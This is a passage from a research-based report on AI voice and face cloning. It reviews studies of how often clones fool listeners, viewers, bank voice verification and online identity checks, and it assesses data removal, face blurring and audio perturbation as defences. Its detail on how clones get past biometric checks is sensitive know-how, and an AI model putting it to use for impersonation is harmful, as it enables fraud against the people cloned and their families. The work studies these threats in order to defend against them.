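Those tests weakly suggest that being in the training set might help even when the user supplies a photo. On a second group of 40 celebrities, the Gemini model's score rose to 0.461, while the scores of MYSTIQUE and InSwapper hardly changed. A general model trained on thousands of pictures of a celebrity might recognise the face in the supplied photo and add what it learned from those pictures. The evidence is weak because many people in the first group were also public figures, the two groups' photos came from different sources, and one older face-swapping system gained 0.057 without any such advantage. A proper test would compare celebrities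 with unknown people, using equally good photos of both.

### Talking video from one photo

Microsoft's VASA-1 (2024) turned one portrait of a person and a speech recording into a video of that person talking, with mouth movements that match the recording. ByteDance's OmniHuman-1 (2025) extended this to the whole body.

Newer systems can combine a cloned face with a cloned voice. *Vorch-Human* (2026) describes a model that generates video from a photo, a voice sample and a script. Penhale's staff photo and voicemail greeting would be enough to use it. The model can also produce five-minute videos from a photo and a full recording. The *LongCat-Video-Avatar 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) rates its freely available, open-source model as competitive with commercial ones, though it notes that current methods often rely too heavily on fixed reference frames to keep a face consistent in long videos.

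The company HeyGen compared five systems in *Avatar V* (2026). All five received the same starting picture and audio, and HeyGen's model, Avatar V, also used a reference video of the person. The company measured ArcFace similarity to a reference image and had trained staff rate how well each video preserved the person's identity.

| | ArcFace similarity | Human rating, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Real footage | 0.861 | Not rated |
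| Avatar V | 0.840 | 4.98 |
| Kling O3 Pro | 0.838 | 4.18 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 0.823 | 4.84 |
| OmniHuman 1.5 | 0.732 | 4.70 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.714 | 4.34 |

Kling O3 Pro came a close second by ArcFace score but last by human rating. The raters may have noticed wrong movements or a face that changed during the video, which a comparison of single frames can miss. The reference video gave Avatar V almost no advantage over Kling in ArcFace score, so it presumably helped mainly with how the person moved. HeyGen ran the test on its own product, and an independent comparison might rank the systems differently.

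All these ArcFace scores are high because the task is easy. *IConFace* (2026) reports an average ArcFace similarity of only 0.612 between different real photos of the same person. The 0.861 for real footage suggests that HeyGen's reference images came from the same recordings, with the same lighting and hair. A model can do well on such a test by copying the starting picture. *AnyPhoto* (2026), a paper on generating group portraits, therefore relies mainly on similarity to a second real photo that the model did not receive.

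The expression in the reference photo seems to matter little. *Expressively Controllable Talking Face Generation via Identity-Aware AU Conditioning and Neutral-Reference Debiasing* (2026) reports an ArcFace similarity of 0.82 from a neutral photo and 0.81 from an expressive one, though this too is similarity to the reference. The videos were less accurate, with flatter skin, when the paper's model was given an ArcFace embedding of the photo instead of one from CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions. ArcFace embeddings leave out whatever varies between photos of the same person, including detail needed for a convincing picture.

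### What the model has to invent

A portrait shows one side of a face, in one light, with one expression. If Penhale's mouth is closed in the photo, the model has to guess what her teeth look like to make a video of her talking. It will give her teeth that suit a woman of her age and appearance, probably fairly straight ones, because most people's are. Such a guess is right for many people, but not for those with an unusual feature.

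The same applies to her profile, the back of her head and any scar on the side away from the camera. In the tests by Cheng and colleagues, one person wore make-up on a cheek that only the third photo showed. The make-up was missing from the result until the model received that photo.

Movement is even harder to predict from a still picture. A photo shows almost nothing about how Penhale walks, when she blinks, or whether she talks with her hands. A recording of her voice provides the rhythm of her speech, but the model has to supply the gestures and small expressions that go with it. HeyGen argues for using a reference video because it shows these habits. The company has a product to sell, but a photo can't contain that information.

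Image models do not mark the parts they have invented, and a more capable model may only make those parts harder to spot. Ren and colleagues used general image models to repair blurred, low-resolution or dark photos. The results looked like good portraits, but the faces had changed, especially when the damage was severe. Someone who used such a model to sharpen a blurry office-party picture of Penhale could get a crisp photo of a woman who only resembles her.

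Penhale's sister would probably notice the wrong teeth or an unfamiliar smile, but a customer who knows Penhale only from the firm's website has seen nothing that would show that they were wrong.

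## When a clone passes for the person, tested on people and identity checks

*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) tested how well similarity scores from eleven speech networks predict whether listeners think two clips came from the same person. It compared the scores with 124,876 judgments by 1,290 listeners. After allowing for chance disagreement between listeners, the best network's scores explained 61% of the variation in their answers.

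The similarity scores also overstated how alike synthetic voices sounded to listeners. Listeners were more likely to say that two voices belonged to the same person when the pair had a higher score, but the effect was weaker if one of the voices was synthetic. With the best network, an increase in score that raised the share of "same person" answers by 13 percentage points for real recordings raised it by only about ten points for synthetic ones. Most of the synthetic voices in this comparison were blends of two people, so the figure for ordinary clones may differ.

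In experiments, listeners usually judge either whether two clips come from the same person or whether a clip is real. An AI voice can pass one test and fail the other, since a smooth one may sound human without sounding like Penhale, and a slightly robotic one may still be recognisably her.

### Whether listeners hear the same person

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 Americans with a commercial service from ElevenLabs. They gave the service two short recordings of each person reading aloud, probably no more than about ten seconds in total. They then played pairs of clips to 304 people, who did not know that some of the voices were synthetic. For pairs from two different people, they chose voices that a recognition network rated as alike.

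Tang and Groh used interviews and podcasts with 100 American public figures. They used a service from the company Cartesia to make each clone from a single recording, typically around 12 seconds long. When they paired two different people, the two always matched in sex, age group and broad accent group.

| Share of "same person" answers | Barrington and colleagues (median listener) | Tang and Groh (average) |
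|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone | 83% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two people | 11% | 26% |

The clones scored lower in the newer study, but its listeners also had more trouble with real recordings. Its clips came from different interviews, and people sound different from one interview to another. The speakers in Barrington and colleagues' older study recorded all their clips for one project, presumably in one sitting. On a scale where 0 is a similar-sounding stranger and 100 is the real person, the clones score 77 in the newer study and 81 in the older one, where (83 − 11) / (100 − 11) = 0.81. The comparison is crude because one column gives medians and the other averages, but the two studies' results are closer on this scale than in the raw percentages.

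Some clones were much more convincing than others. For 26% of the clones in Tang and Groh's study, most listeners thought the voice belonged to a different person, and for another 16% listeners were evenly split. With only about ten judgments per clone, some of that variation is due to chance.

The results show that about ten seconds of reference speech is often enough to fool a listener who doesn't know the person. Neither team varied the length of the reference, so the results don't establish the minimum.

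### Whether listeners think a voice is real

Barrington and colleagues played single clips to another 300 people and asked whether each voice was real or AI-generated. The listeners judged 39% of the clones to be real, compared with 67% of the real recordings. They could somewhat tell the difference, but they were wrong about more than a third of all clips.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, got a more worrying result with the same ElevenLabs product. They cloned 40 people's voices from about four minutes of read speech each and played one sentence per voice to 50 British listeners. The listeners judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human, a difference small enough to be chance. When the test was repeated with 50 new listeners, the figures were 70% and 72%.

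The longer reference may have helped, but how the team prepared the clips probably mattered too. They removed background noise, breaths and other sounds from every clip, and regenerated clones with obvious faults. In Barrington and colleagues' study, the six clips that all 300 listeners judged correctly were real recordings containing background noise, mouth clicks and hesitations. Real recordings without such sounds are harder to recognise as real.

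Whether listeners judge a voice to be human also depends on the other clips in the experiment. Lavan and colleagues used the same 40 real recordings three times. Listeners called 81% of them human when the rest were generic AI voices, 62% when the rest were clones, and 72% when the rest included both. A claim that some percentage of clones "pass as human" is therefore hard to interpret without the figure for real voices in the same test.

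*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports the largest study of this question, an online game. In each round, players hear one clip, decide whether it is real, and then see the answer. The 1,768 players judged clips from 138 speech systems, only some of which imitate particular people.

| Share of clips judged real | Real recordings | Synthetic voices |
|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 67% | 39% |
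| Lavan and colleagues, clones only | 62% | 58% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones and generic voices | 72% | 70% (clones) |
| Müller and Choong, commercial systems | 64% | 39% |

Players in the 2026 game were about as good at spotting fakes as players in a similar 2021 game (71% correct, down from 73%) but worse at recognising real speech (64%, down from 73%). Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of all recordings. That is plausible, but a different mix of real clips or different players could also have lowered the score for real speech. The steady score for fakes is only partly reassuring because the 2026 game included many older systems. Players spotted about 75% of the fakes from one older type of system but only 61% of those from commercial services.

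Practice helps a little at best. Players in the game got 67% of their first five rounds right, and those who had played more than 15 rounds got 71%. Some of that gain may come from weaker players giving up sooner. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports a laboratory experiment in which brief training changed listeners' brain responses to AI voices but didn't make the listeners better at identifying those voices.

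Listeners may judge longer and more spontaneous speech more accurately. In a follow-up with 30 listeners, Barrington and colleagues found a median accuracy of 57% for read clips, 77% for unscripted clips, and 83% for clips that mixed the two. The unscripted clips also tended to be longer, and the team could not separate the effect of length from that of spontaneity. They suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions.

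Listeners did much worse in one small study, *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026). The 22 participants heard the openings of scam calls and correctly told human from AI voices only 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. The AI voices were generic, so the study didn't test cloning. The eight human clips came from two men reading scripts that included every "um" and "uh", and most listeners judged five of these clips to be AI, perhaps because hesitations sound fake when read aloud.

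### People who know the voice

Almost all of these listeners were judging the voices of strangers or public figures, while a scammer who cloned Penhale's voice might call her sister. The sister might notice the clone because she knows details of the voice that a stranger would miss. But she has also heard Penhale with a cold, half asleep and on bad phone lines, so she might excuse a clone that sounds slightly off.

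There is some evidence that people notice flaws in clones of voices they know. Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025), in *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, recorded pairs of people who knew each other and cloned their voices. Forty-seven of these people rated clips of their own voice and their friend's voice for qualities such as trustworthiness and competence, and 47 strangers rated the same voices. The strangers tended to rate the clones higher than the real recordings. People who knew the voices rated the clones the same or lower, and gave better ratings to clones that sounded more like the person. However, a listener could notice that a friend sounds less trustworthy than usual without realising that it isn't the friend.

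*You Creep! It Really Worked!* comes closer to a real scam. In this 2025 telephone study of seven pairs of relatives or friends, one member of each pair received a call in the other's cloned voice, from the other's number. The combination was highly persuasive, and participants thought it would work especially well with a story about a family emergency. The study had 14 participants and no comparison calls, so it can't separate the effect of the voice from that of the familiar number.

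A clone might also be less convincing when it has to sound upset. In *A barrier or a booster?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that Mandarin speakers recognised emotions less accurately and more slowly in AI voices than in human ones. They did not test whether listeners still believed they were hearing the right person.

The large listening experiments did not use telephone audio either. A phone line removes some of the fine detail in a voice, which probably hides faults in a clone but also makes a real person harder to recognise. Listeners who expect a poor line can blame it for anything that sounds odd.

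### Pictures and videos of people the viewer knows

With pictures, knowing the person seems to do little to help people spot a fake. For *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) collected photos of 100 celebrities. They gave each photo to ChatGPT without naming the person and asked for a new picture of the same person in a different pose. They then matched the new pictures to the originals in colour and sharpness and cropped both sets to the head and neck.

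In one experiment, 115 people judged whether pictures of celebrities, shown with the celebrity's name, were real or generated. They were right 52% of the time, no better than guessing. According to the team's statistical model, participants judged 68% of the generated pictures and 70% of the real ones to be real.

The people who knew a celebrity's face best were more accurate on real photos than those who knew it least, at 79% compared with 59%. Those who knew the face best were slightly less accurate on generated pictures, at 29% compared with 34%. Familiarity seems to have made viewers more willing to accept any good picture of the person, which is consistent with their making allowances.

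Real photos for comparison helped more than memory did. When another 127 people saw two genuine, labelled photos next to the picture they were judging, they identified 56% of the generated pictures. The task was much harder without the labels. A further 120 people saw three pictures of a celebrity and had to decide which one, if any, was generated. When one of the three was generated, they picked it out 33% of the time, against 25% for guessing. When all three were real, they wrongly said one was generated half the time.

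These results may not carry over to Penhale. ChatGPT's image model had probably seen many photos of the celebrities in training, and recognising an actor differs from recognising a sister. The tight cropping also removed hands, backgrounds and other places where generators make mistakes. *What you see is not what you get anymore* cites a study in which more than 50,000 people correctly identified 76% of generated pictures, including full-length and group shots. That study used several generators, so the cropping is only one possible reason for the gap.

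The evidence on video is older and more mixed. Barrington and colleagues cite two studies in which people were only slightly better than chance at spotting fake videos of someone talking, and one in which people told real political speeches from fake ones with at least 80% accuracy. All three predate the 2026 video generators. Politicians are also a special case because many viewers know how they speak and what they are likely to say.

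### How a cut-off decides who gets in

A bank that identifies callers by voice stores an embedding of each customer's voice, computes another from the caller's speech, and accepts the caller if the similarity score is above a chosen cut-off. Raising the cut-off reduces false acceptances, where the bank accepts someone who isn't the customer, but increases false rejections, where it turns away the real customer.

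Because voices can be cloned, a bank that verifies customers by voice has to measure how often it falsely accepts synthetic copies of a customer's voice, as well as other people's real voices. The *WildSpoof Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2025), written for a competition between verification systems, therefore requires tests with both, and with the customer's real voice.

Suppose that Penhale's bank runs these tests and gets the following made-up results:

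| Cut-off | Penhale rejected | Other people accepted | Clones accepted | Cost per 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1% | 2% | 95% | 486 |
| 0.50 | 3% | 0.1% | 80% | 428 |
| 0.60 | 15% | 0% | 50% | 391 |
| 0.70 | 45% | 0% | 20% | 523 |

The last column uses the weights of two official competitions, as given in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026). Of every 1,000 calls, 940.5 come from the customer, 9.5 from other people using their own voices, and 50 from clones. Each rejected call from the customer adds 1 penalty point, and each accepted call from anyone else adds 10. At a cut-off of 0.60, the bank rejects 15% of Penhale's 940.5 calls, adding 141 points, and accepts 25 of the 50 clones, adding 250. The total of 391 is the lowest in the table.

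Even the best cut-off accepts half of the clones, because a stricter one would reject Penhale too often. If the bank had not tested clones, the best cut-off would have been 0.40, at about 11 points. The bank could then have advertised a false acceptance rate of 2% while accepting 95% of clones.

The best cut-off also depends on the weights. If accepting a clone added 100 points instead of 10, a cut-off of 0.70 would give the fewest points in the table, and in nearly half of Penhale's calls the bank would have to give her another way to prove who she is.

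### Cloned voices against verification systems

*Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) reports that a leading speaker-verification model with a false acceptance rate of 0.01% for real voices accepted clones at high rates from all three cloning systems tested. The clones' average similarity to their targets was above 0.55, close to the 0.6 to 0.8 typical of two real recordings of one person. There may be no cut-off that cleanly separates clones from real recordings of the same person.

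The obvious remedy is to add a detector for synthetic speech to the speaker check. *Joint Optimization of ASV and CM tasks* (2026) explains that both are needed, because a speaker check can accept a good clone and a detector cannot tell whether a real voice belongs to the customer. Müller and Choong's own detector missed about 16% of the fakes from systems built like language models, its worst category. If the bank added a detector like that at the 0.60 cut-off, and the errors of the two parts were unrelated, the share of clones accepted would fall from 50% to about 8%. The errors may well be related, though, and a detector also rejects some real callers. Müller and Choong warn that detectors often do badly on speech systems they were not trained on.

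ASVspoof 5, a public competition, tested such defences on a large scale. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *ASVspoof 5*, report that the attacks seriously weakened the organisers' baseline systems and that the competitors' entries did much better. The final test used 16 kinds of attack, including cloned speech and audio altered to mislead the defences, according to *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025). The organisers also compressed many recordings to imitate real transmission and storage, which made the competition more realistic than a test on studio audio. But the entrants had built their systems specifically to resist spoofing, so a bank's existing system might perform more like the baselines, or worse.

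Clones can also match the wrong person. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (2026) describes tests on clones of professional voice actors, using Japanese speech and a recognition network built for English. With a cut-off based on real recordings, 12% to 19% of the clones matched an actor who was not the target. A network trained on Japanese might do better. Forensic software has a similar problem. *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios* reports an equal error rate of 6% for real recordings and 20% when the recording in question was a clone. This is the error rate at the cut-off where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. An investigator who relied on such a match could accuse the wrong person of making a call, or conclude that a scammer had cloned someone whose voice only sounds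 similar.

### Generated faces against remote identity checks

When someone opens a bank account online, the bank typically compares their face with the photo on an identity document and checks that a live person is in front of the camera. *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025) calls these checks face verification and liveness detection.

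Face verification alone probably offers little protection. In the face-swapping tests described earlier, some clones had higher similarity scores than a second real photo of the person. A bank that set its cut-off low enough to accept most genuine customers would accept many such clones too. Most of the protection therefore has to come from liveness detection.

Liveness detection can also fail. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) cites earlier research in which a face animated from a single photo defeated several commercial liveness systems, and says that later security tests of commercial providers found the same. This shows that such a clone can succeed, but not how often one would get past a given bank today. A European standard for identity checks now requires independent tests of whether a system detects generated video substituted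 for the camera feed. Results from those tests would be much more useful than a general claim that a product detects deepfakes, if they also showed how often real customers were wrongly rejected.

### Which threshold matters for which harm

If Penhale's sister gets a call in a cloned voice saying that Penhale has been in an accident, the clone only has to be good enough that the sister doesn't question it. The closest laboratory figure is the 83% from Barrington and colleagues, whose listeners did not know that any voices were synthetic. As the team points out, those listeners were concentrating on the voices, whereas the sister would be thinking about the accident. But unlike them, she knows the voice. An imperfect clone made from an eleven-second voicemail greeting could well be enough for some such calls, but nobody has measured how often. Participants in the telephone study suggested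 that families agree on a code word, which works however good the clone is.

A stranger who sees a fake video of Penhale online doesn't know what she looks like, so the likeness hardly matters. The video only has to look real and carry a caption with her name. Likeness matters more for Teller, whose face millions of people know, but viewers accepted generated pictures of celebrities about as often as real photos. The suspicion that Müller and Choong describe creates a different problem. If a third of listeners mistake a genuine recording for a fake, Penhale may struggle to prove what someone said to her, and Teller could dismiss an embarrassing but genuine recording as fake.

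Whether a bank accepts a clone depends on the bank's cut-off and other checks, not on whether the clone would fool a human listener. A clone could score 0.65 and get into Penhale's account even if her sister would recognise it as fake within a sentence. To estimate that risk, the bank needs the acceptance rate for clones made with current systems, measured at its own cut-off and over the phone lines its customers use.

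## Experiments that remove or alter a person's data before training

Removing someone's data before training has advantages over trying to fix a model afterwards. An image generator trained without any captioned pictures of Teller can't connect his name with his face, and nobody can recover his likeness from its parameters, because it never learned one. Removal also respects people's wishes. Someone who doesn't want a company to train on their photos or recordings has a reasonable objection even if the model could imitate them anyway.

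Experiments suggest that removal works when a user types a name. It does almost nothing against cloning from a reference or by fine-tuning.

### Retraining a speech model without ten people

The Voicebox experiment by Kim and colleagues is the most direct test of removal for voices. They used LibriHeavy, a 50,000-hour corpus of audiobook recordings derived from LibriLight, and picked ten readers at random from those with a typical amount of speech, between about 7 and 77 minutes each. The ten averaged 20 minutes each, or a little over three hours in total. The team retrained the model without these readers. They also trained the original model further on everyone else's recordings, to see whether it would gradually lose the ability to imitate the ten.

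To test each model, they gave it three-second clips of the ten readers, and of other readers whom none of the models had trained on. The average similarity scores were:

| Model | The ten readers | Readers outside the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everyone | 0.708 | 0.649 |
| Trained from scratch without the ten | 0.687 | 0.643 |
| Trained on everyone, then further without the ten | 0.675 | 0.658 |

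The right-hand column shows how much scores can change for people whose data the team did not touch. Those people's scores fell by 0.006 in the model trained from scratch, so removing the ten readers' recordings probably accounts for only about 0.015 of the 0.021 drop in the readers' scores. Scores for pairs of real recordings of the same person vary far more than that, with the middle half of the pairs the team compared scoring between 0.57 and 0.76.

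The table also shows why it is misleading to compare people inside a training set with people outside it. In the original model, the ten readers scored 0.059 higher than the outsiders, but 0.044 of that gap remained in the model that had never trained on them. So most of the gap came from the ten being easier to clone, perhaps because of how their recordings sounded. When the team repeated part of the study with a different corpus, LibriTTS, outsiders scored higher (0.610) than ten speakers from the training set (0.503).

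Removing ten readers changes so little because Voicebox still learns from the remaining 7,000 or so to continue speech in any voice it is given. Kim and colleagues therefore developed Teacher-Guided Unlearning, which changes how an already trained model responds to particular voices.

A second speech model, the open-weight StyleTTS2, shows a similar pattern. *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning* (Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely the unmodified model imitated different speakers. Average similarity was 0.88 for people in its training set, and for people outside it, 0.85 in a test with one speaker and 0.90 in a test with 15. The scores are high because the recognition network is lenient, and clones scored around 0.7 even against other people's voices. This is weaker evidence than the Voicebox experiment because the team did not retrain the model with any person's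 data removed.

The Voicebox result might not hold for someone whose speech makes up a large part of a corpus. None of the ten speakers had more than about 77 minutes of speech, and removal could have a larger effect for a professional narrator with hundreds of hours in a small corpus. The study's listeners also never heard the retrained model, so the comparison depends on one recognition network.

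### Removing people from image collections

With faces, removal should work much better against prompts that contain only a name. *GLIDE* (2021) describes an extreme version, in which OpenAI removed images containing people from an early image generator's training data to limit misuse. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers then could not get the model to draw people at all. Few users would accept that limitation today.

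Creţu and colleagues tested a narrower filter, which removes pictures of children from collections that also contain adult sexual content. Child-safety groups recommend this so that an image generator can't combine the two. The team trained generators from scratch on two public collections, with and without the filter, and used a harmless subject as a stand-in for the tests. The models trained on filtered data could still draw children, but less reliably, and the children looked older.

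One reason was that the filter missed some pictures of children. The team compared more than 20 automatic ways of finding them, and the best found 94% of the pictures that showed a child but also wrongly flagged 35% of those that did not. In the larger collection, which had 34 million pictures, the filter left an estimated 519,000 pictures of children.

A filter with a similar miss rate may protect moderately well-known people better than very famous ones. If it found 94% of Teller's 40,000 captioned photos, 2,400 would remain, several times the imitation threshold of the older image generators. It would have to find more than 99.25% of them to leave fewer than 300. For a local councillor with 250 captioned photos, finding 94% would leave only 15.

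A filter for one person could be more accurate than a filter for children, because the developer can compare every picture with known photos of that person. Searching captions would not be enough, because a name can be spelled more than one way, as Thandiwe Newton's was. But comparing faces raises the problem of biometric consent again.

A large company could manage the computing required. Creţu and colleagues needed eight graphics processors for nine days to check the 34 million pictures. At that rate, 2.3 billion pictures would take about 4,800 processor-days, or a week on 700 processors.

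Filtering also removed more than the team intended. The model trained on the filtered version of the larger collection had trouble drawing playgrounds, presumably because most of the playground photos had children in them. Models trained on filtered data were also less likely to draw a young woman when asked for a woman or a mother. Removing one person's pictures should cause much less damage, though removing Teller's would also remove many pictures of his co-stars.

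The study also tested the models on three child actors who became famous after both collections were complete. The team first checked that the models could not draw the actors by name, then fine-tuned the models on a few ordinary photos of each actor, which enabled them to produce likenesses. Five raters judged whether the resulting pictures showed the right child, and their confidence was about the same for the filtered and unfiltered models. With three actors and five raters, the study could have missed a small difference, but average confidence was slightly higher for the filtered models, and the study found no sign that filtering protected anyone against fine-tuning.

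Even perfect removal doesn't prevent fine-tuning. To test this, Creţu and colleagues used Sprigatito, a Pokémon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. The model could not draw it from its name or from any of 20 descriptions. After fine-tuning on 200 pictures, it drew Sprigatito wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts. When the team scrambled the letters of the name, so that the model could not use the Spanish word for "kitten" within it, the model still succeeded in 85. Like Sprigatito's name, Penhale's has no associations in the model until someone supplies pictures.

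These experiments tested people and characters who were absent from the start. Removing a famous adult's pictures and retraining would test the name route more directly. This would cost about $600,000 at the scale of Stable Diffusion, but much less with collections like those Creţu and colleagues used. Researchers could remove pictures of 50 celebrities from the 34 million, retrain once, and see how many of the 50 the model could still draw. They could also remove only 90% or 99% of each person's pictures to learn how thorough a filter needs to be.

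### Hiding faces instead of deleting pictures

A developer can also keep the picture and hide the face. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) tested whether this makes ImageNet, a standard collection for training models to recognise objects, less useful. Only three of its 1,000 categories are types of people, yet 17% of its images contain at least one face, often of someone who happened to be holding or standing near the object. They found the faces with Amazon's detector and paid people to correct its mistakes.

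Researchers trained several kinds of model on images with the faces blurred or covered by a grey box. When each model had five guesses at the object in a picture, accuracy fell by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points with blurring and by 0.3 to 1 point with grey boxes. Models trained on the altered images were about as good a starting point for other tasks as models trained on the originals.

Hiding faces also has little effect on the accuracy of much larger models. In *Privacy Blur*, Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2025) trained MetaCLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with text, from scratch on 2.1 billion captioned images with the faces hidden in different ways. Its accuracy at recognising objects in ImageNet was 64.8% with the original images, 64.4% with blurred faces, and 64.8% with each face replaced by its average colour. Hiding faces lowered scores more, by up to 2.5 points,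 in a separate test of models that estimate a person's pose.

The Meta team also found that ordinary blurring hides less than it appears to. Blurring spreads information across neighbouring pixels without destroying all of it, so some can be recovered. To avoid exposing real people, the team tested this on numbers and licence plates. Text-reading software recognised 35% of the characters on lightly blurred plates, and 88% after the team partly reversed the blurring. With heavier blurring, the figure rose from 26% to 60%. Replacing the whole area with one colour left nothing to recover, and the software scored 22% both before and after the attempted reversal, apparently by guessing.

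Covering faces with a single flat colour therefore looks like a better choice than blurring them for models that recognise objects, because it protects people more and did not reduce performance in the MetaCLIP test. Neither method makes a person unidentifiable, though. Yang and colleagues point out that someone's height, clothing or surroundings can still reveal who they are, and a caption with their name certainly would.

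A model that generates images of people will presumably learn to draw blurred faces if every face in its training set is blurred. These results, like those from CommonPool's blurring, therefore don't show that hiding faces does little harm to the performance of such a model.

The available test on image generators largely avoids this problem. *Unlocking Pre-trained Image Backbones for Semantic Image Synthesis* (2023) used images with blurred faces to retrain a generator that turns a labelled plan of a scene into a picture. The generator's FID, which measures how much generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, worsened by 0.3 to 1.8 across three image collections. But the real pictures used for comparison also had blurred faces, so drawing people with blurred faces would not worsen the score.

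A developer could instead hide only the faces of people who opt out. That would break the link between Teller's name and his face but keep the rest of each picture, including his co-stars. It should work about as well as deleting the pictures, but it depends on the same imperfect search to find them.

### What it would take to stop cloning from a reference

Since each person contributes so little to a speech model's ability to clone, preventing zero-shot cloning would mean removing most of the voices. Results from Jia and colleagues in 2018 give a rough idea of how few could remain. Their clones of audiobook readers failed when the model was trained on 98 speakers but were recognisable when it was trained on about 1,200. A newer model might need fewer speakers, so a developer would probably have to cut its training set to a hundred people or fewer.

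Asking everyone for consent would not achieve this. The Voicebox model that imitated the ten removed readers was trained on recordings that audiobook volunteers had put in the public domain. A cloning model trained on a thousand new volunteers who had explicitly agreed to that use could probably still clone Penhale from her voicemail greeting, even if she had refused consent herself.

If all Cornish speakers opted out, the effect might be larger, because models reproduce unfamiliar accents less well. That would protect Cornish people a little, but it would also give a worse clone to anyone who wanted one, for example because they had lost their voice to illness.

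Limiting a model to a hundred voices would also damage other uses of speech technology. Voicebox can repair a recording because it can continue a voice that was not in its training data. A model that could not imitate new voices would fill in the damaged part in someone else's voice. Kim and colleagues covered half of each recording with loud noise, after which a speech recogniser got 47.9% of the words wrong. When Voicebox replaced the noisy half, the error rate fell to 2.4%, and the similarity to the speaker rose from 0.213 to 0.666, close to the 0.689 of the clean recordings.

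Speech recognisers need varied training data too. *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026) describes recognisers trained on artificial recordings in cloned voices. With 80 voices, making more than 50 recordings of each brought no clear improvement on one collection of real children's speech and gave slightly worse results on speech from outside it. With a fixed total of 8,000 recordings, having eight voices read each text instead of one lowered the word error rate on the outside speech from 20.9% to 19.8%, even though the recogniser was trained on far fewer different texts. This small gain suggests that training on the same words in several voices helps a recogniser cope with new speakers.

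A developer could largely avoid this drawback by training its recognisers on many voices and its speech generators on only a few. The generators could still read text aloud in a few licensed voices, which is enough for navigation or audiobooks, but they could not give patients back their own voices or dub actors in theirs. The restriction would bind only that developer, because others can download the large public corpora. Someone might also add cloning to a restricted generator, as the Kandinsky team did with its own video model.

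### Altering recordings and photos before publishing them

People who don't expect developers to remove their data can alter it before they publish it. Software can add a disturbance that is meant to be too faint for people to notice but strong enough to mislead a model. Anti-DreamBooth (2023) does this to photos so that a model fine-tuned on them produces poor images of the person. AntiFake and SafeSpeech apply a similar method to speech.

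In one such method, described in *FreeTalk* (Pu, Feng and colleagues, 2025), the software computes an embedding of the original recording with a speaker recognition network. It then adjusts the disturbance step by step to move the altered recording's embedding away from the original's while keeping the sound similar. A cloning model that picks up similar features will then imitate a different voice. A stronger disturbance protects better but makes the recording sound worse.

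Pu and colleagues identify two weaknesses in earlier methods. The disturbance often works well only on cloning models similar to those it was designed for, and the speaker cannot know which model someone will use. Earlier methods also calculate a new disturbance for every clip, which is slow for anyone who publishes a lot. FreeTalk can calculate one disturbance per speaker and reuse it on recordings of any length. To make the disturbance more durable, FreeTalk adds random noise, shifts the audio in time and changes the volume while searching for it. Pu and colleagues report strong protection against five speech synthesis models in their own tests of the method.

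*RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) is a broader comparison by outsiders. It tested 18 open-source cloning models on clean recordings, recordings altered by several protection methods, and recordings with plain random noise of a fixed strength. SafeSpeech and a variant called SPEC were generally the most effective and disrupted most of the models. This is better than one might expect given the criticism that protections fail on unfamiliar models.

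The protections succeeded partly because the cloning models were weak. Two of them, MOSS-TTSD and Spark-TTS, did badly with noisy recordings as well as protected ones. Across the 18 models, everyday background noise also made clones less accurate, as it did in the Turkish system. A protection is only worth using if it degrades a clone more than the same amount of ordinary noise would.

Protection can also survive simple noise removal. Jin and colleagues ran recordings protected with SPEC through a widely used noise-removal program and cloned the voices again. The clones improved slightly for some models but generally remained clearly worse than clones made from the original recordings. This is encouraging because noise removal is an obvious thing for a casual impersonator to try. However, the program was built to remove traffic noise and echoes. A tool designed to remove this kind of protection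 might do much better, but the comparison did not include one.

It is less clear whether the protection would survive an upload, because websites and phone networks compress audio, which discards faint details like those that make up the disturbance. *RVCBench* tests the effects of compression and telephone sound, but on the finished clones rather than the protected recordings used to make them. To find out, researchers would have to upload protected recordings to the main platforms, download them and clone the voices.

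The likeness scores in the comparison also come from a recognition network. People took part in tests of naturalness and emotion, which don't show whether a protected clone still sounds like its target. A clone with a lower likeness score could still convince Penhale's sister on a bad phone line.

*RVCBench* covers only speech, but photos raise similar problems. Social media sites shrink and compress pictures, so a protection for photos would have to work after those changes and against unfamiliar image models.

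The bigger problem for both is that the protection stays fixed while the models improve. A recording that Penhale alters today has to be protected against models that developers release years from now. If the alteration fails against one of those models, she can replace the recording on her own website, but not the copies other people have downloaded.

Altering new recordings doesn't protect old ones. Teller's films and the agencies' photos of him are already circulating, and he doesn't control most of them. Penhale can alter her next voicemail greeting, but anyone who saved the current one has eleven seconds of unprotected speech, and anyone who talks to her can record more. A few seconds are enough for a clone, so a single unaltered clip can make protecting the others useless.

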